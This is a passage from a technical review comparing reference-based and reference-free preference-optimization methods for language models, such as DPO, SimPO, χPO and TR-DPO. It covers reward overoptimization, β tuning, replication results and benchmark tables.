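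Every model was trained with SFT on Reddit posts and their summaries, then for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones. At that sample size, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evidence comes from the pattern across runs rather than any single comparison.

With all three losses, win rates among the finished runs rose with distance from the reference up to a point, then fell. The same pattern appeared within runs. At loose settings (small β), most models did best in the first quarter of the epoch, then declined while their KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of an epoch was about 180 steps, and the learning rate warmed up for the first 150, so the decline began soon after warmup ended. The exact peak is uncertain because each run had only four intermediate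 checkpoints.

The law from the gold-reward experiment also fitted these results, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as d grows than that the law's logarithm is correct. The law also cannot hold at very large distances, because it falls without limit and a win rate cannot go below zero.

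At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model overoptimized less. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, but they kept the reward model the same size. A DPO policy is also its own implicit reward model, so a larger policy may benefit the way a larger proxy reward model did.

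IPO kept policies closer to the reference than DPO or SLiC at the same β, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. IPO's finite target for the margin can't fully explain this, because SLiC also stops increasing the margin at a finite value and behaved much like DPO. The difference may come from how each loss treats a margin that has overshot the target, which can happen because updates on one pair also move the margins of others. IPO's squared loss pulls the margin back, while SLiC's loss leaves it alone and DPO's keeps increasing it weakly. Rafailov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

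They found similar curves for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The pattern also extends beyond text. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) applied preference training to models that generate the movements of several agents at once. With few preference rankings, the policy drifted from its reference and got worse. More rankings gave better results at the same distance, although quality still fell eventually. Gao and colleagues likewise found that more comparisons improved gold scores, whereas four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one.

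### What a sweep over β leaves open

These experiments show that a reference is not enough to prevent overoptimization. They don't show how much worse training would have been without one, because every run had a reference.

The runs with the smallest β cannot fully replace that missing comparison, because lowering β both weakens the influence of the reference and delays the point at which a pair stops affecting training. If a policy's margin on a pair is 100 nats above the reference margin, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.007 at β = 0.05 but 0.38 at β = 0.005. The policy trained with the smaller β may deteriorate because it keeps training hard on pairs it has already separated, and a loss without a reference could avoid that by using a larger β.

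KL divergence also rises almost steadily with training time, so a decline in quality at greater distances could come from memorizing the pairs or from too high a learning rate. Lambert suggests that direct methods make the trade-off easier to manage because a developer can aim for a fixed KL distance. The Pythia runs only partly support this. β clearly affected the final distance, but the same β produced very different distances in models of different sizes, so it has to be tuned for each model.

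People labelled the Reddit pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so part of the decline could reflect differences between human and GPT-4 preferences. The main experiments also cover only one task, with short answers. Rafailov and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to use models larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

### Length, accuracy and falling likelihood

DPO tends to lengthen answers, so padding is an obvious possible cause of overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by adding a length penalty to DPO on the 2.8B model. The penalty changed how win rate varied with distance, but win rate still rose and then fell, perhaps even more markedly, so length alone doesn't explain the overoptimization. Close to the reference, the model trained with the penalty did worse than the one trained without it.

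They also measured how much of the variation in implicit reward could be explained by length alone, using responses that each model wrote to held-out prompts. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and when the policy stayed closer to the reference. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference, learns the simplest feature first. If so, keeping the policy close to the reference would limit how much it changes without making those changes any more sensible. However, there is less variation to explain near the reference, so length could explain a larger share of it without the preference for length being stronger in absolute terms.

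The usual training statistics did little to predict the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no better a predictor. A policy can get better at ranking two given responses, which raises its accuracy, while the responses it generates get worse, which lowers its win rate.

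In these runs, win rates improved at first as the preferred responses lost probability relative to the reference, and dropped only later. A developer who stopped training at the first sign of this likelihood displacement would have stopped too early.

### A tree with 27 sequences

Rafailov and colleagues saw probability shift to sequences outside the data in a decision problem small enough to list every outcome. The problem is a tree of three successive choices, with 27 possible sequences. They first trained the network to imitate three of these sequences, then trained it on a preference between two of those three.

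The leaked probability usually ended up on just a few sequences. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 or 0.5 made no consistent difference under DPO, IPO or SLiC. This fits the theory, since none of the three losses determines the total probability of the labelled pair.

One DPO run kept a substantial share of its probability on the preferred sequence, and results varied widely across three repeats. Rafailov and colleagues deliberately made the data scarce to exaggerate the effect. The task shows that probability can leak to unseen sequences during ordinary gradient training, but it doesn't measure the quality of those sequences, so it can't show that the leak causes the fall in win rates.

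### Why the restraint weakens with distance

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer an explanation for why DPO's reference loses its hold. Let ρ = m − m_ref be the amount by which the policy's margin exceeds the reference's. Training starts at ρ = 0, and near that point the DPO loss for a pair is approximately

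log 2 − (β/2) ρ + (β²/8) ρ²

The middle term increases the margin, and the squared term counteracts this. If the responses came from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term would point in the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty. This condition holds at the start of training if the reference model generated the data. As the policy moves away from the reference, the stored responses no longer resemble the ones it generates, and the two gradients point in different directions. Part of the squared term's gradient then lowers the probability of both labelled responses, which raises the probability of other responses.

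Nguyen and colleagues compared the two directions at different values of β in an example with four possible responses. The directions nearly coincided when β was large. When β was small, their agreement dropped quickly and they could even oppose each other. The reference therefore restrains DPO most effectively when the policy has hardly moved and has little need of restraint.

The proposed remedy, IS-DPO, keeps the reference fixed but multiplies each pair's loss by the policy-to-reference probability ratios of its two responses, with a cap to prevent extreme weights. If both responses are 3 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, the weight is e⁻⁶, or 0.0025, and the pair contributes almost nothing to training.

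The IS-DPO experiments used Reddit summaries and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The same gold reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the labels and the evaluation reflected the same preferences. At β = 0.01, DPO's quality still peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined as its KL divergence from the reference grew. Two DPO variants, one with an added supervised term and one with a length penalty, followed the same pattern. IS-DPO settled at about 30 nats from the reference, and its quality did not decline over two epochs.

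### χPO and the attempt to repeat its results

χPO was the one earlier method that avoided the decline in that experiment. Huang and colleagues, who proposed it, ran their own comparison on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B. GPT-4o judged the final models against a baseline, and each figure in the table is an average over three random seeds with its standard error.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
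|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO are indistinguishable, but χPO degrades far less with a bad choice of β or too much training. At β = 0.005, DPO collapses almost completely while χPO's win rate stays above 50%. Some of the difference comes from stronger regularization, since χPO stays closer to the reference in KL divergence at the same β. χPO still overoptimizes, and its win rate at β = 0.05 falls by 8 points between the second and fourth epochs.

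Çağatan and Akgün later reported that they could not reproduce these results with the same family of models and the same summarization data. They mention the failure only in passing, without figures or settings, so it is hard to tell what went wrong. They also failed to reproduce DPO's baselines on the Anthropic dialogue data, where DPO did not beat the SFT model and results varied widely between runs. This suggests that implementation and tuning may explain some of the trouble. Still, the failed replication is a reason not to rely much on a single table from the method's inventors.

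The Llama 3.2 experiment, run by another group on a different model, partly corroborates these results. At more ordinary settings, χPO's results in that experiment were mixed. After one epoch at β = 0.05 on the Anthropic data, GPT-4 chose χPO's answers over the dataset's preferred responses 67% of the time, against 71% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, a χPO model trained on UltraFeedback won 6.9% of comparisons and a DPO model won 5.8%. This roughly fits the pattern in the table above, where χPO has a clear benefit under weak regularization and little or none where DPO is already well tuned.

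### Larger models

The same rise and fall appears in models with up to 34 billion parameters. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Yi 34B on UltraFeedback for several epochs. They measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of its starting model. With DPO, this win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped substantially for every model.

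The peak came much later than in the loosest Pythia runs, which peaked at a quarter of an epoch. Larger models may tolerate more training, as the earlier size effect suggests, but the dataset and training settings also differed. In a set-up like this one, a developer who follows the common practice of making only one pass over the data could stop well before the decline.

Choosing when to stop training is difficult. In Barla and colleagues' experiments, the DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs did not write the best answers. Loss and quality were also only weakly linked in the Pythia experiments. A developer therefore has to generate answers and have them judged throughout training, which removes some of the simplicity that makes offline methods attractive.

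Their own method, PEPO, splits the preference data into parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each, all with the same fixed reference. When answering a prompt, the system favours responses that every policy gives a reasonable probability. If one policy gives a response too high a probability because of a quirk in its share of the data, low probabilities from the others can rule it out. With two parts for the 7B models and three for Llama, win rates rose and then stayed level. Splitting the data further hurt Zephyr and Mistral, because each policy then had too little data to learn from.

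At each method's best epoch, PEPO beat the starting model 76% of the time on Llama, compared with 71% for χPO and 70% for DPO with a supervised term. On Mistral the figures were 87%, 83% and 72%. UltraFeedback's responses came from many other models, which breaks the assumption behind χPO's guarantee and may have put χPO at a disadvantage. PEPO's stability requires more generation time, because it has to run several policies to produce one answer.

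## Experiments that remove the reference

None of the overoptimization experiments removed the reference model. The best-known case for removing it comes from the 2024 paper in which Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO and compared it with DPO and seven other losses.

### SimPO against DPO in 2024

The comparison used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are now several generations old, and trained each from two starting points. In the base setting, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 conversations, and then ran preference training on UltraFeedback. In the instruct setting, they started from the developers' own chat models and generated five new answers from each model to every UltraFeedback prompt. They used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst of the five as the preference pair, so each model was trained on its own answers.

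Their main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. The table gives length-controlled win rates (in percent), which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model | Before training | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
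| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

SimPO beat DPO in every setting, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. But CPO and ORPO, which also have no reference model, did worse than DPO in every setting, by as much as 11.8 points. SimPO's advantage therefore seems to come more from what it uses in place of the reference model than from removing it.

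Results on the other benchmarks were less clear. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical questions and does not correct for length, SimPO's lead over DPO ranged from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and CPO beat both on the Mistral instruct model. MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, hardly separated the methods.

SimPO also raised Gemma 2 9B from 51.1% to 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 when a better reward model ranked the answers. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between anonymous models, Gemma rose from 36th place to 25th. Reference-free training can evidently work well on a stronger model, but comparing Gemma before and after training doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reference.

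Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and peak GPU memory by about 10%. DPO could save as much memory by running the reference model separately from the main training loop, but standard implementations at the time did not do this.

Meng and colleagues also measured how far the policies had moved from the starting model. On the Mistral base model, a smaller β gave better answers despite a larger KL divergence, and they suggest that staying close to a weak model has little value. Their KL estimate averages over preferred responses in held-out data, not over text generated by the policy. It would therefore miss probability that moved to responses outside the data, which is the kind of drift theory predicts.

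### Removing the reference without replacing it

To find out which parts of SimPO mattered, Meng and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the margin γ | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Without length normalization, SimPO falls well below DPO. Without the margin, it stays ahead, although its lead of 1.7 points on the base model is small. (If each comparison is simply won or lost, a win rate of 15% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points.)

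Liu and colleagues ran the closest test of the reference itself, changing nothing else in the DPO loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three passes over UltraFeedback and tuned β separately for each loss. They also tried an unusual reference, the SFT model's probability of a response when it isn't given the prompt.

| Loss | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Average tokens |
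|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 7.57 | 43.5 | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5 | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7 | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2 | 389 |

Removing the reference lowered the score by 3.4 points and doubled the length of the answers. In the SimPO ablation, the version without length normalization scored 3.2 points below DPO on a very similar model. Each figure comes from a single training run, and neither gap is large compared with the noise, but two independent studies produced nearly the same result.

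The model trained without a reference ranked held-out pairs better than the DPO model but wrote worse answers. Its loss directly raises the margin under the policy's own probabilities, so one would expect the model to rank pairs well.

The reference without the prompt still offsets length, because a long response has a low probability with or without the prompt. The answers stayed close to DPO's in length. The remaining gap of 2.6 points may reflect the information an ordinary reference provides about which responses suit the prompt.

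The reference reduced the drift in length that the bare loss caused, but DPO still made answers longer. Among frequent tokens, training lowered the probability of the end-of-response token most, and a smaller β lowered it further. Liu and colleagues note that a drop of 10 nats in a token's log probability makes it about 22,000 times less likely, and that a penalty on whole responses does little to prevent such extremes.

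### How tuning decides the winner

A comparison between DPO and a reference-free method depends heavily on the β chosen for DPO. Liu and colleagues trained three models at a range of values, with these length-controlled win rates in percent:

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
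| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text | 5.52 |

DPO works best when β is close to the value at which training fails, and that value differs between models. Tulu 2 did best at β = 0.02, fell below its starting score at 0.01 and collapsed into degenerate text at 0.005. Mistral tolerated 0.01 but lost almost four points at 0.005. Qwen2 also collapsed, at 0.001, but its scores at the other settings were too close to rank.

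Many early comparisons ran DPO with β far from its best setting. Zephyr, an open chat model from 2023, used DPO at β = 0.1 and scored 13.42. ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, which suggested that the reference model hurt performance. However, DPO scored 16.25 at β = 0.01, higher than ORPO. That lead is less certain than it looks because ORPO's score came from the public leaderboard rather than the same experiment, and the gap is only about 1.6 points.

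An unsuitable β does not explain SimPO's lead in the same way. Meng and colleagues tried DPO with β at 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, which includes the value that worked best for Liu and colleagues. They also chose among four learning rates for every method. SimPO got a wider search, with two values of β and six of γ. If they tried every combination, they ran SimPO 48 times and DPO 12 times. If all the settings were equally good and the runs differed only by noise, picking the best of 48 instead of the best of 12 would add about one point at most, much less than the gaps they found. The wider search could have helped SimPO more if it reached settings that were truly better. Meng and colleagues also did not try DPO with β below 0.01.

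### References stronger than the starting model

A weak reference could also disadvantage DPO, so Liu and colleagues replaced the reference with stronger models while still training the original model. The table shows the best score across values of β.

| Reference | Reference's own score | Mistral 7B after training | Tulu 2 7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 7.57 or 8.50 | 16.25 | 10.46 |
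| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained, probably through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. Mistral gained four points from a reference built on the same base model. With that reference, Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2, did worse than before any preference training, and it collapsed at β = 0.1 and below. A shared tokenizer seems unnecessary, because Tulu 2 did slightly better with Llama 3 as its reference, and Llama 3 uses a different tokenizer.

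This is a lot to conclude from four combinations. Only Mistral's gain and Tulu's collapse are large, and the two results with Llama 3 differ from ordinary DPO by less than a point. The idea of compatibility also came after the results, without a measure that could have predicted them.

The best β was 1 for both of the successful pairings, about 50 to 100 times higher than with the starting model as reference. At a high β, a pair has a large weight until the policy's margin reaches the reference's, and then the weight drops quickly. The reference then acts less as a restraint and more as a target for each pair's margin. That fits the Mistral result, where the trained model matched its reference but did not surpass it. Liu and colleagues also used their best DPO-trained Mistral as the reference for training the original model again. The new model scored 16.75 and its reference 16.24, a difference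 well within the noise.

### Reruns in 2025 and 2026

Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 in the same four settings, and SimPO again beat DPO, by 3.3 to 6.4 points in length-controlled win rate. The replication is only partly independent, because they followed the original set-up closely and reused some of the SimPO team's released checkpoints.

They also tested newer models and a different dataset. SimPO led by 5.8 points on Qwen 2.5 7B and by 2.4 points after training on HelpSteer2 instead of UltraFeedback. On Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, it led by only 1.7 points, and DPO scored higher on both the uncorrected win rate and Arena-Hard. Results from one model aren't enough to tell whether SimPO's advantage shrinks as models get larger.

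Scores for the same method differed more between studies than scores for different methods did within a study. DPO on the Mistral base model scored 15.1 in the SimPO paper and 22.6 in the rerun, which is higher than SimPO's original 21.5. SimPO's score also rose, to 27.3, so most of the change probably comes from something the methods share, such as the starting model or the software that generated the answers. Comparing a DPO score from one paper with a rival method's score from another is therefore unreliable.

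The rerun also included RainbowPO, which normalizes for length and keeps a reference but mixes it with an idealized policy that has a constant margin. RainbowPO averaged 35.3% over the four settings and SimPO averaged 35.6%. The near tie suggests that normalization contributes more to SimPO's success than the absence of a reference. Not every length correction works as well. R-DPO, which keeps the reference and adds a penalty on length, beat plain DPO by at most 2.3 points in the 2024 comparison by Meng and colleagues.

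### Testing the remedy for premature satisfaction

Yuan and colleagues ran these comparisons to test HyPO, their version of DPO that ignores the reference model on pairs the reference model ranks wrongly. The full version of HyPO came first in all four main settings, beating SimPO by 0.5 to 5.5 points.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Uncorrected win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 |
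| DPO with a supervised term | 26.1 | 21.9 |
| HyPO, clipping only | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 30.7 | 26.2 |
| HyPO, full version | 34.7 | 33.6 |

When clipping was the only difference between the two models, the judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. SimPO did better than HyPO with the length correction but worse without it. The evidence supports dropping the reference where it disagrees with the label, but it doesn't show that keeping it elsewhere is better than removing it altogether.

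The full version outperforms SimPO partly because its reference is a model trained with SimPO. Replacing that reference with the SFT model lowered the score from 34.7 to 29.3. Removing the extra fixed margin instead lowered it by only 1.5 points. A developer who wants the 34.7 score has to train a model with SimPO first, which gives up the saving that reference-free training offers.

### What happens to mathematics

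A method can score highest on chat benchmarks and still damage a model's other abilities. Meng and colleagues found the largest losses on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved.

| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
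| Llama 3 8B, base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 67.4 | 64.6 |

Using a reference model did not reliably preserve this ability. Scores fell by almost 20 points with both DPO and SimPO on the Llama 3 instruct model, but never by more than about four with CPO or ORPO. Meng and colleagues credit ORPO's results to its supervised term, which CPO also has. They found much smaller changes in general knowledge.

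Part of the damage may come from how Meng and colleagues tested the models. They suggested that a mismatch in chat prompt format might contribute to the drop. When Yuan and colleagues evaluated the Llama 3 instruct models on GSM8K, the score fell from 74.8% to 73.5% after DPO and to 71.3% after SimPO, instead of to around 50%. On the Llama 3 base model, DPO even improved the score. SimPO still scored below DPO on three of the four models in the rerun, but by only 1.8 to 4.3 points.

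Neither DPO nor SimPO has a clear advantage when the preference pairs are about mathematics. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on between 1,100 and 1,600 pairs of right and wrong solutions. They generated the solutions in four ways and tuned each training method separately. With their best data, SimPO solved 83.2% of GSM8K problems and DPO 81.2%, up from 76.1% before training. On 500 harder problems from the MATH benchmark, DPO solved 52.4% and SimPO 52.0%, a difference of two problems.

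Those figures are for the best of five epochs, and on some of the data SimPO's scores varied much more between epochs than DPO's. With solutions from a tree search, SimPO peaked at 78.0% on GSM8K but averaged 59.7% over the five epochs, while DPO averaged 77.3%. On MATH, SimPO's average fell to 24.2%, while DPO's was 42.8%. SimPO was similarly unstable on GSM8K with chain-of-thought solutions, where Dokmeci and colleagues noticed that many of the rejected answers were repetitive and very poor.

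ORPO stayed stable on all four kinds of data without a reference. Its supervised term is again a likely reason, although Dokmeci and colleagues also trained it at lower learning rates than SimPO. ORPO averaged 77.9% on GSM8K and 49.0% on MATH with the tree-search solutions.

*MDPO* (Lin, 2025) found almost no difference between DPO and SimPO in a smaller comparison. Starting from Qwen2 7B Instruct, DPO reached 81.9% on GSM8K and 54.6% on MATH, and SimPO reached 82.1% and 54.9%. The gap on GSM8K is about three problems. Both methods improved on the starting model by less than one point, so the test was unlikely to reveal a difference between them.

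### Online training without a reference

In online training, the policy can wander away from any fixed dataset. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in this setting. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. For a summary y of L tokens, the reward was one of the following:

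KL penalty: reward model's score − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Entropy bonus: reward model's score − (β/L) log π(y)

Dividing by L stops the policy from collecting a larger bonus simply by writing more. In the KL penalty, the reference already offsets length.

Çağatan and Akgün used β = 0.05 for the KL penalty and tried six values from 0.01 to 0.5 for the entropy bonus. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' summaries with human-written reference summaries.

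| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |
| 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimized | Overoptimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

With the KL penalty, all three models trained stably at a learning rate at which every model with an entropy bonus failed. Lowering the rate by a factor of ten fixed this for the smallest and largest models, but the 2.8B model never beat its SFT starting point with any of the six coefficients, even at one twentieth of the original rate.

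Slow training was enough to keep the 1B model stable without the entropy bonus. At the lower learning rate, the model did about as well with the bonus coefficient set to zero. The bonus shrank over time in the stable runs and grew in the overoptimized ones.

Distance from the starting model was a poor warning sign of overoptimization, since the 2.8B model had overoptimized badly at KL divergences that did no visible harm to the other two models. The distance between successive versions of the policy was more informative. It stayed bounded under the KL penalty but kept growing under the entropy bonus, even in runs that looked healthy early on. RLOO here used PPO's clipping, which limits how much one update can gain by changing a response's probability, but tightening the clip range from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not stop this distance from growing on the 2.8B model.

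Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the entropy term, which increased the reward for responses to which the policy already assigned high probability. If adding any such term to the reward caused the instability, the reversed version should have failed too. On the 1B model, it trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and 0.05 came close to the KL penalty's win rate. On the 2.8B model, it never gave a stable improvement. Small coefficients stalled learning and large ones led to overoptimization, the opposite of the pattern on the 1B model. These results suggest that the entropy bonus itself caused the instability on the 1B model, but they do not explain the failure on the 2.8B model.

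These results come from one task, with summaries of at most 53 tokens, and one random seed per configuration, so chance might explain why the 2.8B model was less stable than both the smaller and larger models. The entropy bonus was also weaker than the KL penalty. For a 53-token summary, the largest entropy coefficient is equivalent to about 0.009 per nat, less than a fifth of the KL penalty's 0.05. The experiment shows that a weak entropy bonus fails where a stronger KL penalty succeeds, but no run compared them at equal strength.

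### Why the KL penalty pulls back

There is still good reason to doubt that a stronger entropy bonus would have worked. Suppose an ordinary summary has a probability of one in ten under both the policy and the reference. A strange summary has a probability of one in a billion under the reference, but training has raised it to one in a thousand under the policy because the reward model overrates it.

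The KL penalty subtracts nothing from the reward of the ordinary summary, because both models give it the same probability. It subtracts β × log(10⁻³/10⁻⁹), or 13.8β, from the reward of the strange one. If the policy then makes the strange summary ten times more likely, the penalty grows to 16.1β and pushes the policy harder towards the reference.

An entropy bonus does not take into account how unlikely a summary was under the starting model. Without the division by length, it adds 2.3β to the ordinary summary's reward and 6.9β to the strange one's, because the strange one is still rarer under the policy. The bonus therefore favors the exploit until the strange summary becomes as common as the ordinary one.

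Çağatan and Akgün describe this as the lack of a restoring force. More exactly, the entropy bonus pulls the policy towards a uniform distribution, under which almost every response is nonsense, so a stronger pull is unlikely to keep summaries sensible. A stronger pull could prevent the policy from settling on a single exploit, but only by spreading probability over other responses regardless of their quality.

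### Why a fixed margin can be enough offline

Offline DPO uses the reference model only to compute a margin for each labelled pair. Replacing the reference therefore means replacing one number per pair, which is much easier than replacing a penalty on every new response.

Çağatan and Akgün recorded those numbers while training the 1B model with DPO. The average reference margin stayed within a fairly narrow range from batch to batch, and they suggest that a constant such as SimPO's γ can serve much the same purpose. But batch averages hide variation between individual pairs that a constant can't match. If the margins of individual pairs had a standard deviation of 20 nats, the averages over batches of 64 would have a standard deviation of only 2.5 nats.

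The SimPO ablation also suggests that the margin, γ, is not essential. With γ set to zero, SimPO lost 4.7 points on one Mistral model and 1.2 on the other, but it still trained without collapsing and stayed ahead of DPO. Something else must keep offline training stable, and the learning rate is the best-supported candidate. Çağatan and Akgün found that the 1B model trained well offline with SimPO at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁶, a rate that works for DPO on this task, it overoptimized at every value of γ they tried, and larger margins made the overoptimization worse.

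On this small model, the reference allowed training to run about five times faster without overoptimizing. That benefit may not carry over to larger models and more varied data. For the Llama 3 instruct model, Meng and colleagues got their best SimPO results at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the highest they tried.

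## Experiments that update or replace the reference

Developers can keep the restraint of a reference without tying the policy to a weak starting model by changing which model serves as the reference. TR-DPO updates the reference during training. Other methods update it between rounds or choose a different one before training begins.

### TR-DPO on Llama 3

TR-DPO's soft update moves the reference's weights a fraction α of the way toward the policy's after every step, so α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. Its hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Gorbatovski and colleagues applied the same rules to IPO and to KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a loss that compares each response's implicit reward with the average over the policy's own responses. The updates added only 3–4% to DPO's training time, but the reference must stay in memory throughout training.

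The largest gains came on Llama 3 8B, trained as in the SimPO paper's base setting, with one pass over UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of about 0.8.

| Reference | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18.2 | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| Soft, α = 0.1 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 18.0 |
| Soft, α = 0.6 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
| Soft, α = 0.8 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
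| Hard, τ = 256 | 20.3 | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| Hard, τ = 64 | 24.3 | 25.4 | 20.3 |
| Hard, τ = 32 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 16.5 |
| Hard, τ = 16 | 26.4 | 25.1 | 11.8 |

For their main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues used α = 0.8 and τ = 32. These settings raised DPO's score by more than 9 points and roughly doubled IPO's, but the soft update barely changed KTO's. KTO did much better at α = 0.6, so its weak result comes from the setting rather than from updating itself.

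The scores in the first row come from the SimPO paper, not from new runs, and a later rerun of DPO on a Mistral model differed from that paper's score by 7.5 points. The other rows all come from one set of experiments, so comparing them with each other is safer. A run had about 478 steps, so the policy was copied once with τ = 256 and 14 times with τ = 32. Going from one copy to 14 raised DPO's score from 20.3 to 27.7, so most of the reported gain appears even without the baseline from the SimPO paper.

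The reason for the gain is less clear. If the policy moves steadily, a soft reference with α = 0.1 trails it by nine steps, and a hard reference with τ = 16 trails it by 7.5 steps on average. The two should therefore weight the preference pairs similarly, but DPO scored 17.2 with the soft reference and 26.4 with the hard one. One possible cause is rounding. If a trainer stores weights at low precision, blending in a tenth of a very small change can leave the reference unchanged.

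On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gains were smaller. DPO's score rose from 40.3 to 43.5 with soft updates and to 42.8 with hard ones, and on Arena-Hard the hard update made no difference. TR-DPO did better than SimPO's 22.0 on the base model and slightly worse than its 44.7 on the instruct model. Updating the reference hardly affected general ability. On MixEval, a mix of knowledge and reasoning tests, the base model averaged 71.2 after DPO and 71.1 or 71.3 after TR-DPO.

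### Mixed results on Pythia

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared each loss with an updated reference against the same loss with a fixed reference, using Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. They used Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries, with α = 0.6 for soft updates and τ = 512 for hard updates, and GPT-4 judged 500 pairs of answers for each comparison. Across the three losses, three model sizes and two tasks, hard updates won more often than they lost in 15 of 18 cases, and soft updates did so in 10. On Reddit with the 6.9B model, DPO with soft updates won 40.0% of the pairs and lost 47.8%.

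The most prominent Pythia results are for hard updates on that same model and task, where wins exceeded losses by 8.4 percentage points for DPO, 14.3 for IPO and 15.0 for KTO. These leads are hard to attribute to the reference update. Training lasts about 573 steps (one pass over 73,396 pairs with a batch size of 128), so the reference changes only once, at step 512, when the learning rate has already fallen to about 13% of its peak. The choice of prompts alone gives each lead a standard error of about 4 points, and differences between training runs may explain much of the rest.

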